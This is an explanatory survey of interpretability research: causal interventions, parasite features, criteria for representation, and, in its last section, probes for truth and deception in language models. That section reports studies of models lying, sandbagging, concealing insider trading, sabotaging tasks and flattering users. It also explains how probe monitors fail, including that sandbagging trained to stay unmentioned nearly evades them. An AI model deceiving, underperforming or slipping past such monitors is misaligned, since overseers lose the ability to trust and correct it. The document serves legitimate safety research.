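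h′ = h_base + [(h_source − h_base)·r] w, with r·w = 1

This lets a small difference in g cause a large change in n. Every row of the table starts from n = −0.5 and swaps from a feminine source into a masculine base.

| Values of g | Reading direction r | Writing direction w | New value of n | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | (1, 1)/√2 | (1, 1)/√2 | 0.5 | Plural |
| −0.1 and 0.1 | (1, 1)/√2 | (1, 1)/√2 | −0.4 | Singular |
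| −0.1 and 0.1 | (1, 0) | (1, 5) | 0.5 | Plural |

The map in the last row rewrites the activation as (g, n − 5g). Swapping the first coordinate while holding the second fixed changes n by five times as much as it changes g.

Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can always produce a parasite feature if three conditions hold. Some direction must separate the two groups of inputs. Pushing far enough along some other direction must control the output. Each group must also be tightly clustered compared with the distance between the groups, so that a push strong enough to change the output between groups doesn't also change it within a group. A second theorem covers rotations, and it requires the groups to be further apart because rotations can't amplify a difference.

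For two inputs in the same group, the proof shows only that the swap does not change the network's answer. The answer after the swap therefore matches the algorithm's only if the network's ordinary answer already did. In the agreement example it didn't, since the model writes "is" after "The woman next to the counter". Ordinary behaviour is therefore enough to refute that implausible hypothesis. Parasites are a serious problem only when the false variable belongs to an algorithm that fits the network's behaviour.

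### Does Llama carry the one?

Adding two-digit numbers is such a case. To add 27 and 64, a person adds 7 and 4, writes down 1, carries 1 to the tens column, and gets 91. One hypothesis, from a benchmark for interpretability methods, is that language models might also have a variable for whether to carry. To test this, an experimenter could take "The sum of 27 and 64 is" as the base and "The sum of 18 and 11 is" as the source. The source needs no carry, so copying its carry variable into the base should change the answer from 91 to 81.

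Llama 3.1 8B answers over 99 per cent of these problems correctly, but earlier work had failed to find the carry variable with rotations. Sutter and colleagues used a slightly more flexible map, which rotates the activation, with its 4,096 coordinates, and then applies an invertible linear map to just two of them. Interventions that swapped one of these two worked well in many layers. Researchers would usually take this to mean that the model has a carry variable and that rotations were too limited to find it.

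Three further tests suggest otherwise. The first removed the two-dimensional subspace at the layer where the swaps worked best. The model's accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces left it at 99.12 per cent on average, with a spread of 0.13. So the subspace can control the answer, but the model's accuracy hardly depends on it. This test isn't conclusive, because later layers can sometimes compensate for the removal, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge.

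In the second test, they trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by some amount other than 10, for example turning 91 into 88. No sensible method of addition has a variable that adds 3 to the answer when the ones digits sum to more than 9. Yet the maps succeeded at least 96.6 per cent of the time for every amount from 1 to 9. This looks like the strongest evidence of the three, because it shows that success with 10 was not hard to achieve. The test works like a control task for alignment maps, in which the researcher replaces the proposed effect with an arbitrary one and checks whether the score falls.

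The third test maps the two-dimensional subspace. For many points across it, the researchers took a random prompt, moved its activation to that point, and recorded how the output changed. They then compared where the prompts' activations normally lie with the regions that produce each output.

In the (g, n) example, the "man" and "woman" prompts are on the left and right sides of the plane, while the regions for singular and plural verbs are at the bottom and top. We can't tell which output region a prompt is in from which side it is on. Sutter and colleagues found this pattern both for the carry and for a real version of the gender hypothesis in Pythia-1b. The inputs separated along one diagonal and the outputs along the other.

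For comparison, they did the same with subject number and verb number, which really are connected. Prompts with singular subjects already lay in the region that produced singular verbs, and prompts with plural subjects in the region that produced plural verbs, so the discriminative and steering directions could align.

The landscape test is useful because it checks whether the network itself puts activations where the algorithm predicts. But perpendicular directions are only a sign of a parasite. Sutter and colleagues define parasites using two "causally independent" directions, and they admit that causal independence is hard to define for a neural network. The tests also don't show that Llama has no carry variable, since it may have one in a non-linear form that these maps can't find.

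### Parasites that generalise

Testing a map on new inputs doesn't always rule out parasites. In another experiment, Llama read sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" and had to judge the sentiment. The adjectives should determine the answer, but Sutter and colleagues trained a map to make the subject determine it instead, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative. When they tested the map on nouns and adjectives that had not appeared in training, swapping between the two kinds of subject still multiplied the probability of the intended label relative to the other label by 37 on average.

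The result makes sense, because the difference between food and entertainment is general. A parasite feature attaches a real distinction in the network to the wrong output, so it will apply to new words whenever the distinction does. New names were a good test for the flexible maps in the earlier experiment, which seem to have memorised details of their training data, but would be a poor test here.

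Rotations aren't completely safe in practice either. When the researchers tested the gender hypothesis on Qwen2-1.5b, the more flexible map had a larger effect than a rotation did. But in GPT2-Medium, the best map of each kind made the intended verb roughly 12 times more probable relative to the alternative. It isn't clear whether rotations matched the more flexible maps because they find parasites easily in that model.

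Sutter and colleagues suspect that other methods have the same weakness. A linear probe for one property might find a direction that also steers an unrelated output. Anyone who steered along it would see an effect and could mistake it for evidence that the model uses the property. They also suggest that a sparse autoencoder could merge a discriminative direction and a steering direction into a single feature.

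### Activations outside the normal range

Checking whether an intervention produces an activation the network would never produce by itself might catch these errors. Interchange interventions can produce such activations even though they copy only values that occur on real inputs, because those values may never occur together. In the (g, n) example, each rotated coordinate has an ordinary value after the swap, but together they give g = 0, which the added neuron never produces.

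Grant and colleagues (2025) call the altered activations divergent and distinguish two kinds of divergence. Harmless divergence occurs only along directions that don't affect the later layers. Pernicious divergence makes the network respond in ways it normally wouldn't, for example by activating a dormant pathway. In the illusion with (d, s), the swap sets s to 1 although it is otherwise always 0, so a check for unusual values would detect the change.

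This check works less well for parasites. In the agreement example, the swap gives n = 0.5, which is normal for a sentence with a plural subject, and g = 0, which is unusual but harmless because the network doesn't read g. A strict check would therefore reject the intervention for an irrelevant reason, while a check limited to the directions the network reads would accept it. The altered activation may land somewhere the model, as Sutter and colleagues put it, "visits naturally, just not from these inputs", so the problem is how the activation got there.

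### When several algorithms fit

An alignment that passes all these tests may still not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) showed that several different algorithms can match the same network, and that one algorithm can match different parts of the same network. They found such cases to be common. Sun and Toneva (2026) point out in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that neither of the two main approaches to interpretation guarantees a unique answer. A researcher can start with an algorithm and look for it in the network, or isolate the important parts of the network first and then try to say what they do.

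Non-uniqueness is a separate problem from parasitism. A parasitic feature could be false even if it is the only match anyone finds, whereas two matching algorithms might both describe the network fairly well at different levels of detail. Non-uniqueness matters more when the algorithms differ on the variable in question. If every algorithm that fits a network has a variable for the subject's grammatical number in the same place, we can say what that part of the network represents without choosing between them. We would have to choose if one algorithm had a variable there for the relation between two words and another had variables for the words themselves.

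Sun and Toneva propose testing whether two networks share an algorithm without specifying what that algorithm is. Their method creates variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task, so the variants presumably work the same way as the original. It then checks whether the two networks' activations are as similar to each other, up to a linear transformation, as they are to the variants' activations. The score is near 1 if they are and near 0 if they are not.

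They tested this on networks that decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six solutions by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 networks for each. Networks with the same solution scored high when compared with each other. Those with different sorting solutions averaged 0.43, and sorting networks compared with counting networks averaged only 0.01. They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on completing a sentence with the right name. The scores were 0.13 between the two families and 0.73 and 0.92 within them, which agrees with earlier findings that the families solve the task differently.

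This could save a lot of work, since an explanation of a small model might carry over to a large one. But the small model still has to be explained first, and if that explanation depends on a parasite feature, finding that the large model works the same way won't correct it. The method also compares activations linearly, which assumes an answer to the disputed question of which maps to allow.

### Which changes of coordinates are safe?

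Asking how a change of coordinates affects interventions may give a more principled restriction on maps. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (October 2026) consider an activation already divided into blocks of coordinates, with each block standing for one concept. They conclude that every possible match between blocks and concepts survives if we change the coordinates in any invertible way within each block and then rearrange them, as long as we keep track of which block each came from. Any other way of mixing blocks breaks at least one possible match.

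XOR again shows what goes wrong. Let the activation be two bits, (x₁, x₂), each standing for its own concept, and re-describe it as

(y₁, y₂) = (x₁ XOR x₂, x₂)

This change of coordinates is invertible, so it loses no information. An experimenter using the old coordinates can set x₁ to 0 and leave x₂ alone, but in the new ones the same operation has to set y₁ to the value of y₂ instead of a fixed value. Recovering the first concept also takes both new coordinates. The map that made a two-variable circuit look as if it had separate variables for each pair of objects used the same kind of mixing.

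If g is one block and n is the other, the 45-degree rotation in the agreement example also mixes blocks. The theorem then doesn't guarantee that interventions keep their meaning after the rotation. They might still keep it, because a map that mixes blocks can preserve a particular match by chance.

Zaghw and colleagues also tried moving interventions between networks. They trained eleven small networks to compress and reconstruct artificial data, and kept the five that did so accurately. They used one of these as the reference, worked out how to change a concept in it, and translated the edit into the other four. The results were close to what the true data-generating process would have produced, with an error of at most about 1.2 per cent of the data's variance. The setting was favourable, because the networks' design matched the way the researchers had generated the data, and the researchers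 could use labelled examples to identify which block held which concept.

A researcher studying a trained language model is not given the blocks. The theorem shows which changes of coordinates are safe, but it assumes a correct match between blocks and concepts, so it can't be used to detect a parasite in that match.

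## Which quantity is the variable about, and can it be wrong?

Matching a variable to the right quantity is hard partly because quantities are correlated. In most English sentences, the subject has the same grammatical number as the noun nearest the verb. A sentence that begins "The key next to the cabinets" is an exception. Let Z be the subject's number and W the nearest noun's number. Suppose that each is singular half the time, that they agree in 90 per cent of sentences, and that a variable h copies W. Then h also matches Z 90 per cent of the time, so I(Z;h) is about 0.53 bits, and a probe for the subject's number would do well even though h depends on the subject only through the nearest noun.

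On "The key next to the cabinets", h takes its plural value. That value is correct if h represents the number of the nearest noun, "cabinets", and wrong if h represents the number of the subject, "key". Mutual information measures only how strongly h and a quantity are statistically dependent, so we can't use it to determine whether h's value is wrong.

### Holding the other quantity fixed

Conditional mutual information measures how much h tells us about Z once we already know W:

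I(Z;h|W) = H(Z|W) − H(Z|W,h)

Take only the sentences whose nearest noun is plural. The subject is plural in 90 per cent of them and h is plural in all of them, so learning h tells us nothing new. The same is true when the nearest noun is singular. Both terms on the right are therefore 0.47 bits, and I(Z;h|W) = 0. If we hold the subject's number fixed instead, h still tells us everything about the nearest noun, so I(W;h|Z) = 0.47 bits. (Conditional probing estimates a version of this quantity for a limited reader.)

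Pohl and colleagues use conditional information to define several conditions on representation. Besides sensitivity, which is I(Z;h)/H(Z), they define:

- Specificity = I(Z;h)/H(h), the share of the variation in h that Z explains.
- Invariance to W = 1 − I(W;h|Z)/H(h|Z), which is 1 if W explains none of the variation in h that remains once we know Z.
- Conditional sensitivity = I(Z;h|W)/H(Z|W), the share of the remaining uncertainty about Z that h removes when we already know W.

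The table shows scores for h as a representation of the subject's number, then as a representation of the nearest noun's number. The formulas for the second column of scores swap W and Z.

| Measure | Subject's number | Nearest noun's number |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.53 | 1 |
| Specificity | 0.53 | 1 |
| Conditional sensitivity | 0 | 1 |
| Invariance to the other quantity | 0 | 1 |

Strictly speaking, the last entry is 1 − 0/0, because once we know W there is no variation left in h. Pohl and colleagues count such a case as full invariance.

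Like mutual information, these scores depend on the choice of sentences. If the two nouns always agreed, H(Z|W) would be 0, conditional sensitivity would be undefined, and no analysis of the data could separate the two quantities. If the nouns disagreed half the time, even the ordinary sensitivity to Z would fall to 0. Neuroscientists therefore often use unnatural stimuli, such as pictures in which the number of dots varies independently of their size.

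The scores also depend on which alternatives the researcher includes. Pohl and colleagues imagine testing for a brain response to the ripeness of apples, using a variety whose red apples tend to be ripe. A response to colour would look like a response to ripeness unless the analysis included colour.

A variable may represent a mixture of quantities. Neurons in the parietal cortex respond to the number of items an animal sees, and several studies found that this response didn't change with other visual features. But a brain-imaging study of humans found that the number a location in this region responded to most also depended on the items' size. The region may represent a blend of number and size, or it may represent number alone only when the task requires it.

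Specificity is of little use for a whole activation. If a network gives every text a different activation, H(h) equals the entropy of the text. With 200 bits of uncertainty about the text and 1 bit about the subject's number, specificity is at most 1/200. But for smaller parts of a network, specificity and invariance can measure a change that mutual information misses, because later stages can't gain information about Z but can discard everything else. Pohl and colleagues give an example from vision. A sophisticated decoder can already read an object's category from early areas, but groups of neurons in later areas respond to the category regardless of the object's orientation.

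### Predicting activations from quantities

A probe's accuracy doesn't show how much of an activation a quantity explains. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, trained ordinary probes on wav2vec2, a speech model. In the best layer for each task, the probes identified the speaker with 94.5 per cent balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 per cent. These numbers are not comparable, because the tasks differ in difficulty. To compare the two quantities directly, the researchers reversed the direction of prediction with what they call an encoding probe:

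1. Describe each moment of a recording with groups of features, such as acoustic measurements, the probable speech sound, the speaker's identity, the word's grammatical role, and a fixed vector for the word.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the model's activation from all the features together, and measure the share of variance it leaves unexplained on new data.
3. Remove one group, refit the regression, and see how much the unexplained variance rises.

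The other groups stay in the regression, so the rise in unexplained variance reflects only what the removed group adds to them. In the example with two nouns, W and Z together predict h perfectly. Removing W leaves 36 per cent of the variance unexplained and removing Z leaves none, so this method correctly favours W, the nearest noun.

In wav2vec2, acoustic and phonetic features each contributed more than the speaker's identity in every layer, although the speaker was easy to decode. But in the top layers of a version trained further to identify speakers, removing the speaker's identity left nearly all the variance unexplained, and removing the acoustic or phonetic features hardly mattered. An ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds from those layers well above the baseline.

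Shen and colleagues also tested whether grammar is decodable only because it correlates with word identity. Removing the grammatical features while keeping the word vectors increased the unexplained variance in both BERT and the speech models. They conclude that grammar makes its own contribution. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the word vectors are a poor substitute for word identity. A linear probe recovered the part of speech from them only 63 per cent of the time, although the word alone is usually enough to determine it. Some of the contribution attributed to grammar may therefore come from word identity.

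Comparisons between features also depend on how many numbers describe each one. Compressing the word vectors from 100 numbers to 25, the same number as in the acoustic group, cut their contribution in wav2vec2 to about 57 per cent of its original value. Shen and colleagues therefore trust comparisons of the same feature across models more than comparisons between features.

A quantity can also account for most of the variance without affecting the network's later computation. Let W and Z now be independent fair bits, and let the activation be (10W, Z). W accounts for 99 per cent of the variance, but the next layer might use only the second number. The encoding probe can't detect this because it involves no interventions.

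### Testing for a mistake

Harding turns her three criteria (information, use and misrepresentation) into tests. She fixes a task, which consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. The information criterion requires only that some probe can predict Z from h on new inputs. The other two require edits to h. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers decode Z, so Harding defines the edits by their effect on a set of stand-ins, namely all the successful probes that could plausibly resemble those layers:

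- An "ablate" intervention makes every such probe less certain about Z.
- A "modify" intervention moves every such probe's prediction towards a chosen value of Z.
- A "correct" intervention is a modify intervention that moves the predictions towards the true value.

Each edit must also leave the predictions of probes for other properties almost unchanged, which Harding calls the control condition.

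The network uses its information about Z if ablating that information makes the output worse in the way we would expect from losing it. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If it loses the subject's number, both probabilities should move towards 50 per cent. If it instead gave "was" 99 per cent and "were" 1 per cent, the output might be worse, but the model would still distinguish singular from plural.

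Similarly, h misrepresents Z on a particular input if a correct intervention improves the output in the expected way. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that someone attributes the error to BERT treating "waltzes" as a verb. To test this explanation, we would edit h so that the probes gave "noun" a higher probability, while keeping their other predictions fixed, and check whether BERT gave "grammatical" a higher probability.

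Harding asks what would happen if h were right about this sentence. An interchange intervention doesn't directly answer that, because it copies the activation from another sentence. It shows what would happen if h were as it was there, and we have to assume that the network represented that other sentence correctly. Harding suggests finding the edit to h by gradient descent, with a penalty for changing the predictions of probes for other properties.

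In practice, researchers can only approximate these interventions, because they can't train a probe for every other property. Correlated properties cause a deeper problem. In the example with two nouns, h is a single bit, so any edit that changes a probe's prediction for the subject also changes the prediction for the nearest noun. The control condition therefore fails, so the test can't establish that h misrepresents the subject. Harding accepts that in some cases like this there may be no fact about which property h represents. She also mentions testing on inputs that separate the properties. If the two nouns differed in number half the time, no probe could read the subject's number from h, so only the nearest noun's number would meet the information criterion.

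### What sets the standard?

A value can be wrong only relative to some standard. Harding takes her standard from the task, drawing on the philosopher Nicholas Shea's 2018 account of representation. As she summarises it, a component represents a quantity if its correlation with that quantity helps explain how the system performs a "task function", a robust behaviour that learning or selection has stabilised.

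Suppose training rewarded the network for grammatical verbs, and copying the nearest noun's number worked because that number usually matched the subject's. By Shea's reasoning, h then arguably represents the subject's number and is wrong in one sentence out of ten. Some philosophers who also appeal to function would disagree, because h worked as it always does and the error came from an unusual sentence. They usually deny that a state misrepresents when the environment, rather than the mechanism, causes the error.

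Whether a value of h is a mistake also depends on which task we choose. Harding observes that a network's training objective is easier to specify than the function of a biological system, but a language model has more than one task. It first learns to predict text, then goes through further training, and finally performs tasks that a user describes in the prompt. People sometimes write "are" after phrases like "The key next to the cabinets", so a plural value of h might be a mistake for a model that should write correct English but useful for one that should predict what people write.

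Yetman objects to making representation relative to a task. A map of Toronto helps explain how its owner gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, and between any other two points in the city. If we say only that the map represents the streets for one journey, we lose most of its value as an explanation. Yetman instead asks whether the information in a state enables robust behaviour related to Z, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in conditions.

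In the agreement example, this seems to favour the nearest noun as what h represents, because the verb agrees with that noun whatever the subject is. That description predicts the verb in every sentence, including the ones the network gets wrong, but it also implies that h is never wrong. The network then produces ungrammatical verbs because it relies on the wrong quantity, and we have to refer to the task to explain why that quantity is wrong.

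Yetman also rejects the requirement that a representation be able to misrepresent. Harding wants misrepresentation to explain failure. But someone who holds an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost, and a driver who uses only highways will do fine with a map that is wrong about every other street. Accuracy therefore doesn't explain success or failure without an account of how the system uses the representation.

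This is a good objection to inferring misrepresentation from performance. Correcting the side streets wouldn't help the highway driver, so Harding's test would miss those errors unless the task included other journeys. The objection is weaker against the criterion itself. The criterion requires only that misrepresentation be possible, and the second map does misrepresent the side streets. The upside-down map is also harder to apply to a network. If every later layer treats the "singular" value of h as plural, it seems more natural to say that we have mislabelled the values.

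### A more complicated algorithm that is never wrong

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues find a problem with using causal abstraction to judge whether a variable is wrong when the network is imperfect. The algorithm specifies what value each variable should take, which might seem to provide a standard that doesn't depend on a task. The earlier network decides whether two pairs of objects are alike, and has a variable B₂ for whether the second pair matches. Suppose it treats one pair of different faces as the same, and therefore gives the wrong answer. We would naturally say that it misrepresents those faces.

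However, we could write a second algorithm that is identical except that its version of B₂ makes an exception for those faces. This algorithm fits the network exactly, and under it the network represents everything correctly. We could do the same for any error, so if we always chose the algorithm that fits best, no network would ever count as misrepresenting anything.

Geiger and colleagues suggest two reasons to prefer the simpler algorithm anyway. The answer may be an error that the system containing the network tends to correct, in which case the simple algorithm describes the behaviour the network is moving towards. Simpler algorithms may also be better guides to unobserved behaviour. Both reasons can be tested. For example, if the exception disappears with more training on the task, that favours the simple algorithm. If it persists and affects related cases, it looks more like part of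 how the network works.

We can't use simplicity to decide which of the two nouns h is about, because "agree with the nearest noun" is at least as simple as "agree with the subject", and it fits the network perfectly. Only the task, or a tendency to correct the mistake, gives us a reason to say that h is wrong about the subject. If we insist on an exact fit, we get a precise description of what the network does now, but we can't call any of it an error. To describe errors, we have to accept a looser fit and justify choosing one imperfect algorithm over another.

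In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) aim to say when a language model has something like a belief. They consider Harding's misrepresentation criterion redundant for this purpose, because a model that represents truth can already assign the wrong truth value to a claim. They already plan to switch the model's internal truth values to see whether the model uses them.

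This is convincing if the variable is about truth, since truth supplies its own standard of correctness. But Herrmann and Levinstein point out that researchers have to test on well-settled claims, where truth coincides with many other properties, such as acceptance by the scientific community. Suppose scientists accept a false claim. A variable that marks the claim as true is wrong if it represents truth, but right if it represents scientific acceptance.

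## How well do probes for truth, belief and deception hold up?

Since about 2022, researchers have trained probes to detect what language models believe, mostly using true and false statements. The truth of these statements is usually well settled, so a probe can classify them accurately by tracking what is true, what people commonly say or what the model believes. The more informative experiments test cases where these three differ.

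### The first truth probes

Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, looks for truth without using any labels. It pairs each yes-or-no question with both answers, giving one text that ends in "yes" (x⁺) and one that ends in "no" (x⁻). It then trains a probe p on the activations to make this loss as small as possible:

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should when exactly one answer is true. The second term keeps the probe from outputting ½ every time.

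Truth satisfies both constraints, but so do many other properties. For example, let s be 1 if the question mentions an animal and 0 if it doesn't. A probe that gives p(x⁺) = s and p(x⁻) = 1 − s has a loss of 0. Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that the same construction gives zero loss for any yes-or-no property of the question. In their experiments, the method tended to find whichever property was most prominent in the activations, whether or not it was related to knowledge.

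Training on labels rules out the animal probe, but the resulting probe may still track something other than truth. In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that other researchers had trained on labelled true and false statements, and the probes failed on negated statements. The same year, Marks and Tegmark found linear truth directions that transferred across topics and sentence structures. Shifting activations along these directions made a model treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

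### Negation and harder statements

Both results could be right, because the answer depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". They then tested the probes on other kinds of statement.

The probes were scored by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, this is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The true statement has the higher score in 8 of the 9 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC of 0 means the probe ranks every pair the wrong way round, so it has found something closely related to truth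 but inverted.

This happened with negation. Probes trained on affirmative statements were almost perfect on new affirmative statements from layer 4 onward, but in layers 4 to 10 they scored about 0 on negated ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". A probe that detected whether the city and country match would produce the same scores. A match makes an affirmative statement true and a negated one false, so truth is the XOR of matching and negation. By the middle layers, the probes handled negation well. An experimenter who tested only one layer could therefore have concluded either that the probes detected truth or that they detected matching, depending on the layer.

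Poulis and colleagues also found that a layer 25 probe trained on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple statements about cities, which is hard to explain by topic or wording. But probes transferred poorly when the statements required counting. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country scored 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82.

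These labels record what is true, but the study didn't check what the model itself would answer. If Llama can't count the German cities in a list, it may have no belief about the total, and a probe's failure there is weak evidence of how Llama represents what it does believe.

### From false statements to deception

A model that repeats its own misconception is not lying, so a truth probe is at best an indirect lie detector. In 2025, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, instead trained linear probes to detect the intention to deceive. Each simple fact in the training data was presented as the model's own statement twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest, and the probes learned to distinguish the two cases. They then transferred to much more complex scenarios, such as concealing insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming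 on a test), with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999.

Later tests were less favourable. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes by the same method on Gemma 2 9B and tested them on ten datasets of the model's own responses. Several came from MASK, a benchmark that first asks what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. The table gives AUROC for the default instructions and for the instructions that worked best on each dataset, chosen from a set written for particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment.

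| Dataset | Default instructions | Best instructions for the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Game in which the prompt tells the model to lie | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The last column is an upper limit, because the researchers chose the instructions after seeing the results. The best single probe for general use, which they chose on separate examples, averaged only 0.721. Across 2,000 probes trained with different settings, the wording of the instructions explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance, and the choice of layer explained only 2.7 per cent. In Llama 3.3 70B, wording explained 71.0 per cent.

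Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Honest and deceptive responses are therefore easy to separate within a dataset, but the direction that separates them in one dataset often fails in another. Either the model represents different kinds of deception differently, as Natarajan and colleagues conclude, or each dataset has different cues in its text that reveal which responses are deceptive.

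### False alarms

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most cases when used as a monitor, if its alarm threshold is strict enough to keep false alarms rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that use tools under pressure, a linear probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8 per cent of falsification cases at a threshold that wrongly flagged 2 per cent of neutral turns, but 18.9 per cent at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent.

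The threshold has to be strict because false alarms can far outnumber correct ones. Suppose that one response in 1,000 is deceptive, and that a monitor catches 18.9 per cent of these while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. In 100,000 responses, it would catch about 19 of the 100 deceptive ones and raise 999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 50 would be correct.

How researchers set the threshold can also affect the result. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes an attempt to replicate Apollo's probe that matched the reported performance only after copying an apparent discrepancy between the released code and the written method. The written method sets the threshold using each response's average score, while the code pools the scores of individual tokens from all the responses. Average scores vary less than single-token scores, so the two procedures will usually give different thresholds.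 This can't explain Apollo's high AUROCs, which don't depend on a threshold, but it affects claims about how many lies the probe would catch.

The same work tested a probe built around the follow-up question "Did you lie?" on 12 models. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on honest and deceptive responses, ranged from 0.68 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 0.93 for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model.

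The most favourable recent evidence comes from *Telling FIBS* (2026), which trained probes on up to 152,980 examples across nine models. At a 1 per cent false-positive rate, the best probe for each agent flagged more steps of ongoing sabotage than a separate language model monitoring the agent, the agent monitoring itself, or the agent's own report. The probes' advantage was smaller when measured by AUROC, and on one benchmark they were ahead for two of the three largest models. Probes did much worse on the smallest model in each family. The paper also tested whether probes could detect if a model's answer under pressure matched the belief the researchers had elicited from it. For Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, probing the model and asking it were both nearly perfect, but probing did better on a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and two Nemotron-3 models.

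### How much does the text give away?

In *AgentDecept*, Gemini produced the deceptive behaviour, and the researchers replayed its transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, to get the activations for the probe. Those activations can reflect Gemini's intentions only as far as the transcripts reveal them. The AUROC of 0.979 therefore measures how well falsification can be detected from the text using another model's activations. This is useful for auditing, but it isn't evidence about what Gemini represented.

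A probe on the deceptive model's own activations can rely on the text in the same way. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, tested this for sandbagging, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. A system prompt may tell the model to underperform, or the model may write in its reasoning that it will. When the researchers filtered out this text, the probes' AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.38.

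They also trained models to show the behaviour without ever mentioning it. On these models, the probe's AUROC was 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered evaluation, and 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74. The sandbagging probe was therefore close to chance where monitoring activations would be most valuable.

This is a serious problem for deception probes, though the trained models are not a perfect test. A model trained to give wrong answers might do so without representing them as deliberate failures, leaving the probe nothing to find. The filtering result doesn't have this weakness. Like an input-only baseline, it shows how much of the score depended on evidence that anyone could have read.

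### The true answer and the expected answer

A probe that ignores surface wording may still track the answer the situation calls for instead of the true one. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game in which the two can differ. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the bit, and the model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite.

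In conversations with allies, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on these conversations could be tracking either. In conversations with rivals, they are always opposites, so the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the expected answer must add up to 1.

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2 9B until it lied to rivals in every test. At the final layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide or discard the truth.

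The second probe had about twice as much data, including labelled lies, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. It does show that the true bit was still linearly readable. A linear probe couldn't have computed the bit from the expected answer and the user's role alone, because the bit is the XOR of the two. However, the prompt states the bit, so the probe may have found only a copy of the input, in which case its success is not evidence about belief.

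Retraining a probe for each condition can be misleading too. Jayabahu tested 14 wordings of an instruction telling Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals. Probes retrained on allies for each wording had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rivals, as if some wordings had reversed the model's representation of truth. But a single probe, trained under another wording and not retrained, had an AUROC of at least 0.875 on all 14.

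Something similar may limit probes trained on ordinary facts. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes for each kind transferred well to the others. The researchers then tested two kinds of lying:

- Sycophantic lies, in which the model first answered a science question one way and then switched to the answer that a supposedly expert user preferred.
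- "Expectation-inverted" lies, which follow an instruction to pretend to be dishonest. Here the user expects falsehoods, so the dataset counts true statements as the lies.

The probes scored only about 0.55 on both datasets. On the second, that score fits neither a probe for literal truth, which should score close to 0 because the labels are reversed, nor a probe for meeting the user's expectations, which should score close to 1.

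A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has a general truth direction, which probes trained on one domain fail to find. That is possible, but the joint probe has to classify true statements as lies in one dataset and false statements as lies in the others, so "truth" is a poor description of what it tracks. Its success also doesn't show that it would work on a new kind of lie, because it was trained on every kind in the test. The researchers warn that new types of deception may evade broadly trained detectors.

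They also tried steering a smaller Llama model with these directions on 1,024 factual questions. On average, domain-specific directions raised the log-odds of the correct answer against a wrong one by 0.05 (about a 5% increase in the odds), while the general direction lowered the log-odds by 0.07. So the direction that best detects falsehoods across domains may play little part in producing truthful answers.

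### Models with false beliefs

One way to separate belief from truth is to give a model a false belief and check whether the probe's output matches the belief or the truth. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not* with false claims, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They either told Llama 3.3 70B the claim in a persuasive prompt or fine-tuned the model on 40,000 synthetic documents written as if the claim were true.

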